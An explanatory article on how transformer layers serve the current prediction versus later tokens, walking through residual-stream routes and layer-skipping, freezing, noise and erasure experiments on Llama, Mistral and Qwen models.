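# Current-token and future-token computation across the layers of language models

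## What does it mean for a layer to work for the current token or for later ones?

A language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Almost every large language model does this with a transformer, a neural network built as a stack of layers. What a layer computes at each place in the text can help predict the very next token, and it can also provide information that the model uses further along. The balance between these two uses changes with depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that skipping a layer in the second half of the model Llama 3.1 70B mostly has little effect on what the model computes at later places in the text. The experiment measured which layers' outputs the later places use, which doesn't show that early layers predict future tokens.

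### Positions, layers and the residual stream

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the standard architecture of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. We can picture such a model as a grid. Each column is a position in the token sequence, and each row is a layer, with layer 1 at the bottom. Token *t* enters at the bottom of column *t*, and at the top of that column the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of being token *t* + 1.

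*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in". The last column reads "in" and gives the highest probability to "New". The surrounding program appends "New" to the text, which adds another column, and that column predicts "York". The program repeats this until there is enough text. Many systems draw each token at random according to the probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one.

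*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which have 32, 80 and 126 layers respectively. To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers often use relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 40 of 80 and layer 16 of 32 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

The vector that travels up a column is a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 3 model and 16,384 in the largest. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for each vocabulary item, and every layer then adds something to it. This running vector is usually called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and layers affect each other only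 by taking input from it ("reading") and adding to it ("writing"). Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other columns. The feed-forward part, also known as the MLP, transforms the vector in each column separately. Write $h_t^{l}$ for the residual stream at position *t* after layer *l*, with $h_t^{0}$ for the embedding. In the version of the transformer that Csordás and colleagues studied, layer *l* performs these steps:

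$$a_t^{l} = \mathrm{Attention}_l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_1^{l-1}),\dots,\mathrm{Norm}(h_t^{l-1})\big)$$

$$\hat h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l}$$

$$m_t^{l} = \mathrm{MLP}_l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_t^{l})\big)$$

$$h_t^{l} = \hat h_t^{l} + m_t^{l}$$

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. Because the rescaling happens on the way into each part, and never to the stream itself, engineers call this arrangement pre-normalisation. It has a convenient consequence. The stream only ever receives additions, so one can say exactly what a layer contributed: $a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}$, the difference between the layer's output and its input. After the last layer, *L*, the model normalises the stream once more, multiplies it by an output matrix and converts the result into probabilities:

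$$p(\text{token } t+1) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_t^{L})\,W^{\mathrm{out}}\big)$$

Only the attention step mixes columns. Every position forms three vectors from its own stream: a query, a key and a value.

$$q_t = W_Q\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_t^{l-1}),\qquad k_i = W_K\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{l-1}),\qquad v_i = W_V\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{l-1})$$

The model compares the query at position *t* with the key at each position *i* up to and including *t*. It then takes a weighted average of the values from these positions, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query better, and multiplies that average by another matrix to get $a_t^{l}$. In practice, a layer runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel (32 in the smallest Llama 3 model), each with its own matrices, and adds up the results.

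The causal mask gives positions after *t* zero weight by adding minus infinity to their scores before the model turns scores into weights. The mask matters in training, where the model processes a whole text at once and could otherwise copy the token it is meant to predict from the next position. It makes no difference during generation, since the later tokens do not exist yet.

Since no information flows from right to left, a column's contents do not change when more text arrives. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a program can therefore compute the keys and values for each position once, store them in the KV cache, and reuse them for every later token. The model then runs in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's columns together and fills the cache. In decode, it adds new columns one by one.

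### Where a layer's output can go

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, point out that a layer has access to earlier tokens only through their keys and values. The rest of its computation uses only the current position. So higher layers at position *t* build on a layer's output there to predict token *t* + 1, while higher layers at later positions can read that output through attention. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, similarly note that the same state vector must both feed the immediate prediction and supply the keys and values that every later position reads.

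A standard transformer computes the keys and values of layer *l* from that layer's input, which is the output of layer *l* − 1, so the keys and values at position *t* don't include what layer *l* adds there. Later positions can first read that addition in layer *l* + 1. As Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Recurrent Transformer*, any two positions interact at most once per layer.

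Suppose a four-layer model has read "Madison", "Square" and "Garden", and each word is one token. We can see all the routes by following what layer 2 writes at position 1, the column of "Madison".

The information can stay at position 1 and pass through layers 3 and 4 to the prediction there, where the right answer is "Square". Attention in layer 3 or layer 4 can also carry it to position 2, where it affects the prediction of "Garden". It can reach position 3 by three routes. Attention can carry it there directly from position 1, in either layer 3 or layer 4. It can also arrive in two hops, with layer 3 carrying it from position 1 to position 2 and layer 4 carrying it from position 2 to position 3. The two hops can't both happen in layer 3, because attention at position 3 in that layer reads position 2 as it was before layer 3 added anything.

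Counting in this way for everything that enters the stream at position 1 gives the following table.

| Written at position 1 by | Layers above | Routes to the prediction at position 1 | Routes to position 2 | Routes to position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the embedding | 4 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| layer 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| layer 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| layer 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| layer 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

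What a layer writes has *m* routes to the next position and *m*(*m* + 1)/2 to the one after that, where *m* is the number of layers above it. Position 2 follows the same pattern but has only one later position to reach, so what layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 write there has three, two, one and no routes to position 3. Until a fourth token arrives, only higher layers at position 3 can use what the layers write there.

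The same arithmetic holds for real models. In an 80-layer model, layer 10 has 70 layers above it that can use its output at later positions. Layer 70 has 10, and layer 80 has none. It follows from the architecture, without any experiment, that the last layer works only for the current prediction. Later positions do use layer 80's keys and values, but these are computed from the output of layer 79, so they contain nothing that layer 80 added.

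The table shows which routes exist, but not how much information each one carries. Layer 41 of 80 has 39 layers above it through which its output could reach later positions. If skipping layer 41 hardly affects those positions, the cause is the trained weights rather than a missing route.

The upward-only rule is a design choice, which other architectures drop. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, noted that a model generating text has already computed the high-level states of all past positions, but its lower layers cannot use them. The rule makes training faster because a standard transformer can process all positions of a layer in parallel. Their Feedback Transformer merges the states from every layer at a past position into one memory vector, which all layers at later positions can read. To test the effect of the rule,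 they gave both kinds of model a list of a hundred moves on a small grid (step forward, turn left, turn right) and asked for the resulting location. In a standard transformer, each update of the remembered location is stored one layer higher than the last, and after a few updates there are no layers left. The standard transformer reached 68% accuracy and the Feedback Transformer reached 100%. Oncescu and colleagues made a milder change. They computed each layer's keys and values from that layer's output instead of its input. In their tests with 300 million parameters, a 6-layer model of this kind had a slightly lower prediction error than a standard 24-layer model (a loss of 2.86 against 2.892).

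All layers, including the last, can also influence later positions through the token they help to select, but only during generation. When the column of "in" produces "New", the program feeds "New" in at the bottom of the next column. This route carries very little information per step. GPT-J-6B, the model in *Future Lens*, has a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens, so one emitted token carries less than 16 bits, whereas the residual stream at each position holds 4,096 numbers. A model can still do a lot with this route over many steps. Csordás and colleagues describe chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, as a form of recurrence that runs through emitted tokens.

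In training and prefill, the text fixes the next token whatever the model predicts, so a layer cannot affect later positions by changing which token comes next. The same is true in an experiment that runs one fixed text twice, with and without some layer, so any difference at later positions must have come through attention.

### Which token is the current one?

In the column that reads "in" and predicts "New", "current token" could refer to either word, and the literature uses it for both. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) use it for the token that the model has just read, as do Ben-Artzy and Schwartz. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use it for the token that the model is about to produce.

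Defining the terms by position removes the ambiguity. At position *t*, the model reads token *t* and predicts token *t* + 1. Current-token computation affects only the prediction made at its own position, while future-token computation changes computations or predictions at later positions. At the position of "in", "New" is therefore the current prediction, and "York", token *t* + 2, is the first future token. Pal and colleagues also start counting future tokens at *t* + 2. Both definitions hold the text fixed. Otherwise, every layer that helped choose "New" would count as working for the future, and the definitions would no longer separate the two kinds of computation.

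Future-token computation can also serve the current prediction. For example, a layer's output at "Garden" may help to predict "is" and also help to predict "New" three positions later, which makes it future-token computation by the definition. The change with depth that Csordás and colleagues call a phase transition (the shift, for short) is therefore from layers that serve both current and later positions to layers that serve almost only the current one.

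Lys and colleagues describe a different change, also called a shift. They compared the residual stream at each depth with the embeddings of the current token and the next one. In the small model Gemma-2-2B, the stream goes from resembling the current token to resembling the next around layer 17 of 26. This comparison measures what a state looks like within its own column and doesn't show whether any other column reads it.

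### Use, decodability and training

Claims that language models "look ahead" mix up three questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

Whether later positions use a layer's output is a causal question, so answering it requires an intervention. Researchers change or remove the layer's output at earlier positions, keep the text the same, and measure the effect at later positions. The layer-skipping result is evidence of this kind.

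To test whether future tokens can be decoded from a state, researchers leave the model unchanged and train a second, usually simple, program to predict those tokens from one vector. In one of their methods, Pal and colleagues fitted a linear map from the residual stream at "in" to the final state of the next column, which yields "York". *ParaScopes* (2025) goes further and makes decodability the test of planning. By this test, a model plans at a given scale, such as a paragraph, if information about the paragraph can be decoded from the model's activations before the model writes it.

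Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reject that definition with a good counterexample. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a decoder could name many future tokens from almost any of the model's states, yet producing the sequence requires no planning. They add that decoders are known to pick up information that the model never uses. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that, in all three model families it tested, a decoder could extract information compatible with a plan at the line break in a text. But swapping activations between runs, which tests whether a model uses such information, showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that site.

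A state can also contribute to a later prediction without containing that prediction. Suppose the state at "Garden" identifies the building, and the column of "in" uses that fact to predict "New". The state at "Garden" need not contain any sign of the words "is located in", or even of "New York".

Does training reward preparation for the future? Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce the average of the prediction errors $\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots$ at all positions of a text. All columns share the same weights, but one can ask how the weights as used at position *i* affect each error. For a text of *T* tokens, Monea and colleagues split the resulting gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights, into two parts:

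$$\text{gradient} = \frac{1}{T-1}\Big(\underbrace{\sum_{1\le i\le T-1} g_{ii}}_{\text{own prediction}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{1\le i<j\le T-1} g_{ij}}_{\text{later predictions}}\Big)$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the gradient of the error at position *j* with respect to the weights as used at position *i*. The first term trains the computation at position *i* to improve the prediction made there, and the second trains it to improve predictions at later positions. With three predictions, there are three terms of the first kind and three of the second (position 1 for the errors at 2 and 3, position 2 for the error at 3). Over a training text of 4,096 tokens, there are about four thousand terms of the first kind and more than eight million of the second, but these counts don't show how large the terms are.

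Ordinary training therefore contains a signal that favours preparation. Because this signal travels back along the routes in the grid, it does not reach all layers equally. The feed-forward part of the last layer writes only into the final state of its own column, so the second term is exactly zero for its weights.

A training signal that favours preparing for later tokens may have little effect on what a model learns. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish pre-caching, where a model computes features because they will help later, from breadcrumbs, where features computed for the current prediction also happen to help later. Researchers cannot distinguish the two by skipping a layer, because removing a useful feature harms later predictions in the same way whichever part of the gradient produced it.

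## What happens to later tokens when a layer is skipped?

Skipping a layer is the most direct way to test whether later positions use its output. Csordás and colleagues skipped each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B on ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. They chose maths because earlier studies had found that researchers can skip, swap or parallelise layers with little harm on most tasks, with maths the notable exception. Solving a maths problem also ought to involve intermediate results that the model builds on in higher layers. If upper layers prepare anything for later tokens, it should be easier to see in maths than in ordinary prose.

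### Skipping one layer

The program first runs the model normally on a problem and records the residual stream at every position after every layer. It then runs the same text again and skips one layer, *s*, by passing the layer's input on unchanged:

$$\bar h_t^{s} := \bar h_t^{s-1}$$

The bar marks the second run. All layers above *s* still operate, but on a stream that lacks whatever layer *s* would have added.

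The next step is to measure how much each higher layer's behaviour has changed. Write $c_t^{l} = h_t^{l} - h_t^{l-1}$ for the contribution of layer *l* at position *t*. The relative change in that contribution is

$$D_t(s,l)=\frac{\lVert c_t^{l}-\bar c_t^{l}\rVert_2}{\lVert c_t^{l}\rVert_2}$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

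Suppose the stream has only two numbers. In the normal run, layer *l* receives (10, 2) and passes on (13, 6), so it contributes (3, 4), a vector of length 5. In the run without layer *s*, layer *l* receives (8, 2) and passes on (11, 3), so it contributes (3, 1). The two contributions differ by (0, 3), which has length 3, so the relative change is 3/5 = 0.6. The relative change would be 0 if layer *l* added exactly what it added before, 1 if it added nothing, and 2 if it added the exact opposite, (−3, −4).

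We compare contributions because comparing whole streams would count the skipped layer's missing addition again at each higher layer. In the example, the streams entering layer *l* already differ by (2, 0), because the second one lacks that addition. This difference stays in the column all the way up, even if every higher layer behaves as usual.

The formula gives one number per position. Csordás and colleagues took the maximum over all positions and all ten problems, which leaves one number for each pair of a skipped layer and a higher layer. An 80-layer model has 3,160 such pairs, and they show the numbers as a heat map.

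They also measured the change in the output at the top of each column. If $y_t$ is the list of probabilities the model gives to the possible next tokens, and $\bar y_t$ is the same list when a layer is skipped, the change is $\lVert y_t-\bar y_t\rVert_2$, and again they kept the maximum. For example, if skipping a layer moves the probabilities of three tokens from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the change is about 0.42. The largest possible value is about 1.41, which occurs when the model is certain of one token in the first run and of a different one in the second.

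### Skipping a layer only at earlier positions

This procedure skips the layer at every position, so a change at position *t* could come from skipping it at *t* or at earlier positions. To separate the two, Csordás and colleagues sampled a split position, $t_s$, skipped the layer only at positions up to and including $t_s$, and measured the effect only at later positions. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), which applies the same method to models of protein sequences, gives the bounds as $1 < t_s < T-1$ for a sequence of *T* tokens, so there are always positions on both sides of the split.

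Suppose we run an 80-layer model on "Madison Square Garden is located in" and skip layer 50 only for "Madison", "Square" and "Garden". The later tokens, "is", "located" and "in", still go through all 80 layers. Since the text is fixed, any change in the computation at "in" must come from the first three tokens through attention, and layer 51 is the first layer where it can appear.

A change at a later position in this version is therefore evidence of future-token computation, as defined by position.

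The text needs to stay the same when the layer is skipped. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a related design on Qwen3-8B. It skipped a layer only while the model processed the prompt, then restored the layer and let the model generate an answer. The end of the prompt is a natural place to separate earlier tokens from later ones. But if the altered model generates a different token at some step, everything after that step changes too, and the measurement no longer isolates what passed through attention.

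### The results for Llama 3.1 70B

The two measurements and the two versions of the skip give four results. In the table, the lower half means roughly layers 1 to 40 and the upper half layers 41 to 80.

| Effect on | Layer skipped and effect measured at all positions | Layer skipped up to the split, effect measured after it |
|---|---|---|
| contributions of higher layers | strong for the lower half, weaker for the upper half | strong for the lower half, very small for most of the upper half |
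| output probabilities | large for both halves | large for the lower half, very small for most of the upper half |

Some layers at the very top are exceptions, and skipping them does affect later positions. Csordás and colleagues separately measured how much each layer adds to the residual stream and found that the last few layers add more than the others in the upper half. Skipping one of them therefore changes the stream more, which may partly explain the effect.

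The left-hand column of the table looks odd at first. If skipping layer 60 hardly changes what layers 61 to 80 do, how can it have a large effect on the output? The answer is that the model makes its prediction from the sum of all contributions:

$$h_t^{L}=h_t^{0}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}c_t^{l}$$

Skipping layer 60 removes $c_t^{60}$ from this sum even if every other term stays the same. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the upper layers adjust the current prediction mostly independently of one another.

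The same equation shows why the two results in the right-hand column are closely connected. After the split, layer 60 runs as usual and adds its contribution, so the output can change only if the contributions of layers 61 to 80 change. Since these contributions barely change, we should expect the later predictions to barely change too. Measuring the predictions is still a useful check, because twenty small changes in the same direction could add up to a large one.

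I would put more weight on the comparison between the two output results, if it were not slightly uneven.

 

Upper layers add less to the stream, relative to its size, than lower layers do. But skipping an upper layer still has a large effect on current predictions, so its small effect at later positions can't be explained simply by there being little to remove. The all-positions version of the test skips the layer at more positions and takes the maximum effect over more positions, which tends to produce larger numbers. Some gap between the all-positions effect and the effect at later positions would therefore appear even for a layer that contributed equally to current and later predictions. This difference in measurement can't explain why the gap is so much wider for upper layers than for lower ones.

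Upper layers still matter when a model generates text. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing most layers does little damage in tests that only score the likelihood of given answers, where just the first few layers are critical. In the paper's generation tests, the middle and deeper layers were indispensable for reasoning and for coherence over long passages. Experiments on fixed text don't measure how skipping a layer affects later tokens by changing which tokens the model emits.

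### Which layers use which

Skipping a low layer disturbs every layer above it, so a large effect on a higher layer doesn't show that it used the skipped layer's output directly. Suppose layer 20 uses layer 10's output, and layer 30 uses layer 20's output but not layer 10's. Skipping layer 10 will still change layer 30, because it changes what layer 30 receives from layer 20.

Csordás and colleagues therefore made a second set of heat maps, which show "local effects". They took the recorded streams from the normal run, subtracted the contribution of layer *s* from the input of one higher layer *l*, and recomputed only that layer:

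$$\tilde h_t^{l-1}=h_t^{l-1}-c_t^{s}$$

They measured the relative change in layer *l*'s contribution, as before, and did not pass that change on to any other layer. In the example, subtracting layer 10's contribution from the input of layer 30 does not change layer 30's contribution, because that input still contains everything layer 20 added.

In the version restricted to later positions, the subtraction applies only up to the split. Layer *l* then receives its normal input at every later position, and only the keys and values it computes at earlier positions are different. If its contribution changes after the split, its attention must have been using what layer *s* wrote before the split. In the corresponding test by Zhang and colleagues, the subtraction also covers the positions where they measured the effect, so their result mixes information from earlier positions with information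 from the same position.

The maps for later positions contain sparse bright spots, some of them for pairs of layers that are far apart. Csordás and colleagues interpret the spots as mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, such as induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. For example, if a text contains "Madison Square" and, much later, "Madison" again, a head in a lower layer records at the position of "Square" that the preceding token was "Madison". At the second "Madison", a head in a higher layer attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of "Square" as the next token. Removing the lower layer's contribution at "Square" would prevent this match and produce a bright spot for that pair of layers. The maps identify only layers, so confirming that a spot is an induction head would require examining the individual heads.

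Other experiments suggest that most pairs of layers depend on each other only weakly. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one layer typically affects only a few of the layers above it. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025), Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues ran consecutive pairs of layers in Llama 2 7B side by side, so that the second layer of each pair no longer received the first one's addition. Without retraining, average benchmark accuracy fell by about 1.5% and the model processed text 1.19 times as fast. The experiment tested only neighbouring layers and didn't separate effects within a column from effects on later columns.

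The subtraction used in local-effect maps works only if layer *s*'s contribution is still in the stream at layer *l*. If a layer in between has cancelled that contribution, subtracting it leaves its exact opposite in the stream, an input that layer *l* would never normally get. Such cancelling may be common in the lower half of the model. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found that layers in the first half of Qwen 2.5 models mostly add vectors that point against the existing stream, which they interpret as erasing features. Some bright spots for low layers could therefore be artefacts.

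### How much does a small effect prove?

Ten maths problems contain a few thousand tokens at most, so if later positions need an upper layer's output only once in ten thousand tokens, the experiment would probably miss it. Testing only maths is less of a worry, because Hu and colleagues repeated the skipping experiment on Qwen 2.5 models with both GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, and found a similar pattern.

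A small maximum change is stronger evidence than a small mean change that skipping a layer had little effect. Suppose the relative changes at five positions are 0.02, 0.01, 0.60, 0.03 and 0.04. Their mean is only 0.14, even though one position changed by 0.60, the maximum. If the maximum for an upper layer is 0.05, then no position in the sample changed by more than 0.05.

Large values are less informative because a single unusual position can produce one. The ratio can also be large because layer *l* normally adds very little at that position. A contribution of (0.03, 0.04) that changes by (0, 0.03) gives a ratio of 0.6, the same as the much larger change in the earlier example. The heat maps are therefore stronger evidence that later positions make little use of the upper layers than that they make heavy use of every lower layer.

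Zhang and colleagues, who also used ten GSM8K questions, found the largest disturbances when they skipped middle layers. For whole-layer skips, they averaged the contribution vectors over positions before comparing the runs. Changes of (0, 3) at one position and (0, −3) at another would cancel out, so a small value in their results is weaker evidence of a small disturbance than a small maximum would be.

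Depth also tilts the comparison between layers. Since higher layers have fewer routes to later positions, some decline with depth would appear even if all layers wrote equally useful information. A helpful control comes from Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, who trained models with 1.7 billion parameters in two ways. Some had their full depth from the start. Others began shallow and grew during training, as the researchers repeatedly inserted copies of existing layers in the middle. They compared the finished models by their depth score, a measure from Csordás and colleagues:

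$$d=\frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

$e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer *l* on later positions, so *d* is the average layer number, weighted by effect. A three-layer model with effects of 3, 2 and 1 scores 1.67, and one with effects of 1, 2 and 3 scores 2.33. The grown models had consistently higher scores than the ordinary one, especially on maths. This shows that training can shift these effects to later layers, and that the skipping procedure can detect the shift. The effect of skipping a layer therefore depends on more than the number of layers above it.

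A more basic objection is that skipping a layer puts the model into a state that did not occur in training. Higher layers may then behave differently because their input is unusual, not because it lacks any particular information. Normalisation alone can cause this. Suppose the stream is (3, 4, 12), which has length 13, and the skipped layer supplied the 12. Without that layer, the stream is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Normalisation divides by the length (leaving aside a constant factor), so a higher layer that uses only the first number receives 3/5 = 0.6 instead of 3/13 = 0.23, although the skipped layer did not change that number.

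Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe the problem more precisely for single neurons and similar components. They gave models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and placed every possible intervention on a component on a scale where +1 is its normal value, −1 is its value for the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint. If a neuron has the value 6 for the true statement and 2 for the false one, setting it to zero, as researchers often do, puts it at −2, further from normal than the false statement would. The responses of later components followed nearly straight lines between +1 and −1 but levelled off beyond −1. Skipping a layer sets thousands of numbers to zero at once, whatever their natural range.

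This objection mostly weakens the evidence about how lower layers affect later tokens. An unnatural input usually adds to the measured effect, so some of the large effects of skipping lower layers may have nothing to do with the information those layers carry. Skipping upper layers has small effects at later positions even with this addition.

The effect of removing a component can also understate its contribution, because other parts of the model make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* reports that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that normalisation alone offset around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average, with individual values capped between 0 and 100%. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation played a much smaller role, accounting for at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined.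 They trace most compensation to components that already oppose the removed signal in the intact model, so removing the signal also removes the opposition.

Compensation of this kind would reduce the effect on the output, but it should be visible in the relative change in each layer's contribution. A layer that makes up for a loss adds something different from what it normally adds. The contributions at later positions barely change when an upper layer is skipped at earlier positions, so compensation is unlikely to be hiding a large effect there.

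Plain duplication is harder to rule out. Suppose layers 50 and 55 both write at "Garden" that the building is in New York, and a head in layer 70 at "in" needs only one copy of this fact. If we skip either layer, the head can still read the other layer's copy, so nothing changes. Both layers therefore appear irrelevant to later positions, even though skipping both would remove the fact. An experiment that skips one layer at a time cannot detect this, however many problems it includes. Detecting it requires intervening on many layers' output at once, as in the residual erasure that Csordás and colleagues also tried, which replaces a position's entire stream.

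## How deeply must earlier tokens be processed for the current one to be predicted?

In 2024, before the layer-skipping experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz damaged the states of earlier positions from a chosen layer upwards while leaving the current position intact. They proposed that a model works in two stages, first gathering information from earlier tokens and then processing it mostly at the current position.

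They tested three 32-layer models: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B. The simplest task had 194 questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?", each preceded by one solved example so that the model would answer with only a name. They also used 1,000 questions from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in an accompanying paragraph, and 100 news articles for the models to summarise. All three models were poor at arithmetic, so for sums of single-digit numbers they used Llemma 7B, a model tuned for mathematics. Even Llemma solved only about 80% of the two-number problems and 50% of the three-number problems. They did not train any of the models further to compensate for the damage.

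### Freezing the earlier positions

The mildest manipulation is freezing. The program runs every column normally up to layer *k*, then stops updating all columns except the current one, at position *t*:

$$\bar h_i^{l} := h_i^{k}\qquad\text{for every earlier position } i<t \text{ and every layer } l>k$$

In "Madison Square Garden is located in", freezing at layer 16 means that the hidden states of the first five tokens stop changing after that layer, while "in" is processed through all 32 layers. When "in" attends to "Garden" in layer 25, the model applies layer 25's key and value matrices to the output of layer 16 for "Garden".

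This is the same as skipping layers 17 to 32 together at every earlier position. Skipping only one layer can make it look unimportant if another of those layers writes the same fact, and skipping them all together avoids this problem.

On the capital-city questions, all three models did about as well as usual when the states of earlier tokens were frozen for the top half of the layers. Freezing them from layer 16 onward didn't hurt Llemma's arithmetic either. So for these questions, the upper layers add nothing at earlier positions that the model needs to get the answer right. A drop in accuracy would have been harder to interpret, because layer 25, for example, was never trained to read states from layer 16.

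However, an intact model might use information from an upper layer even if it doesn't need that information to answer correctly. Accuracy on short answers is also an insensitive measure. Layer skipping is more sensitive here because it detects changes in what each layer contributes even when the answer stays the same.

### Replacing their states with noise

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also replaced the earlier positions' states at layer *k* with meaningless vectors and let the higher layers run on them. In one version they shuffled the numbers within each vector, so that (3, 4, 12) might become (12, 3, 4). In the other they drew random numbers and rescaled them. Both keep the original vector's length, which is 13 in this example. The higher layers therefore add to a stream of the usual size that contains nothing about the text.

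| Task and model | Freezing does no harm from | Noise does no harm from |
|---|---|---|
| capitals, all three models | about layer 15 | about layers 20 to 25 |
| arithmetic, Llemma | layer 16 | about layer 29 |
| SQuAD, Llama 2 | about layer 20 | layers 25 to 27 |
| SQuAD, Yi | layer 25 | never entirely |
| SQuAD, Mistral | layer 30 | never entirely |

On the capitals task, accuracy usually stayed near chance up to some layer and then improved abruptly. That layer ranged from 8, for freezing in Llama 2, to 25, for shuffling in Yi. In arithmetic, accuracy improved more gradually. In summarisation, freezing roughly the last 30% of layers didn't lower Llama 2's score and lowered Mistral's slightly, but noise lowered both models' scores substantially.

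Mistral's result on SQuAD is the clearest exception to the two-stage picture. The model matched its normal performance only when freezing began at layer 30 of 32, although it tolerated freezing from the middle layers on the capitals task. So the depth at which earlier tokens need no more processing can vary by task, even within one model.

Noise did harm at higher layers than freezing did. Freezing stops further computation at earlier positions but leaves what the lower layers wrote there for the current column to read, while noise destroys that too. On the capitals, the layers between about 15 and 22 evidently still read the earlier columns, but the information they used was already there by layer 15. The noise results alone would not separate late reading from late writing, and only writing counts as future-token computation by the upper layers.

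Noise may also make a model seem to need its earlier tokens through more layers than it does. Attention weights add up to one, so a head must distribute its full weight even when no token has useful information. Any weight on the random vectors adds random content to the current column, which may do more damage than losing the original information.

### Swapping Italy for France

A third manipulation avoids meaningless vectors by using a state from another prompt. The program runs a question about France and saves the state of "France" after layer *l*. It then runs "What is the capital of Italy?", replaces the state of "Italy" after the same layer with the saved one, and runs the higher layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz paired countries whose names have the same number of tokens, so that the states would line up.

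The architecture determines the result of a swap at either end of the model. A swap at the embedding is the same as typing "France", so the answer should be "Paris". A swap after the last layer cannot change the answer from "Rome", because no layer remains to read the country's column. Each model showed a clear transition between these two ends, and swaps in the top third of the layers had no effect on the answer.

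Once the swap stops working, no later layer needs to get the country's identity from the country's own column, but the final column may not have received that information yet. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, notes that lower layers copy a question's content into the tokens between the question and the answer. The final position can then get the content from those tokens, even when researchers block its direct access to the question. The question mark after "Italy" could hold the country's identity in the same way. Freezing and noise don't have this problem, because they act on all the earlier columns at once.

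### Erasing one token's state

The residual erasure that Csordás and colleagues tried in 2025 uses a gentler replacement than noise. They first averaged the residual stream at each layer over all positions in a set of GSM8K problems. Writing $\mu^{l}$ for that average, they then overwrote the state of a single token:

$$\bar h_i^{l} := \mu^{l}$$

All other positions keep their normal states at that layer, and the higher layers run on the result. The measure is the largest change in the output probabilities at any answer token. Repeating this for every token and layer shows how far up the model each token's states still affect those probabilities.

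Such a map could show whether a model solves a long sum step by step. A model that solved 2 + 3 + 4 by first finding 5 and then adding 4 might not use the 4 until the layers above those that computed the 5. Erasing the 4 would then matter at higher layers than erasing the 2 or the 3. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, all the tokens of an arithmetic problem were about equally important until the middle of the model, and erasing any of them later had little effect. The pattern was less clear for a question that required combining two facts, but erasing tokens in the second half of the model again had little effect. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same results, while the newer Qwen 3 models used the tokens through more of their layers.

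Erasing a token's state removes everything the layers above *l* would have written from it in the token's own column, even if several layers would have written the same information. Copies in other columns survive, so an erased token may look unimportant only because its neighbours have already collected its content. Freezing every earlier position addresses this problem. Neither method alone rules out all forms of redundancy, but different forms would be unlikely to produce the same drop around the middle of the model.

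The average is closer to a natural state than random numbers are, but it isn't neutral. It comes from maths problems, so higher layers may still receive information that the text is about maths. Erasure would then be too weak for arithmetic and slightly misleading for a question about facts.

Csordás and colleagues checked the maps with integrated gradients, a method that doesn't overwrite a state outright. An ordinary gradient measures how much an output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount, which can miss an input whose effect has levelled off. Take an output equal to the smaller of *x* and 1, with *x* = 2. The gradient there is zero, although lowering *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$, and multiplies it by the distance:

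$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

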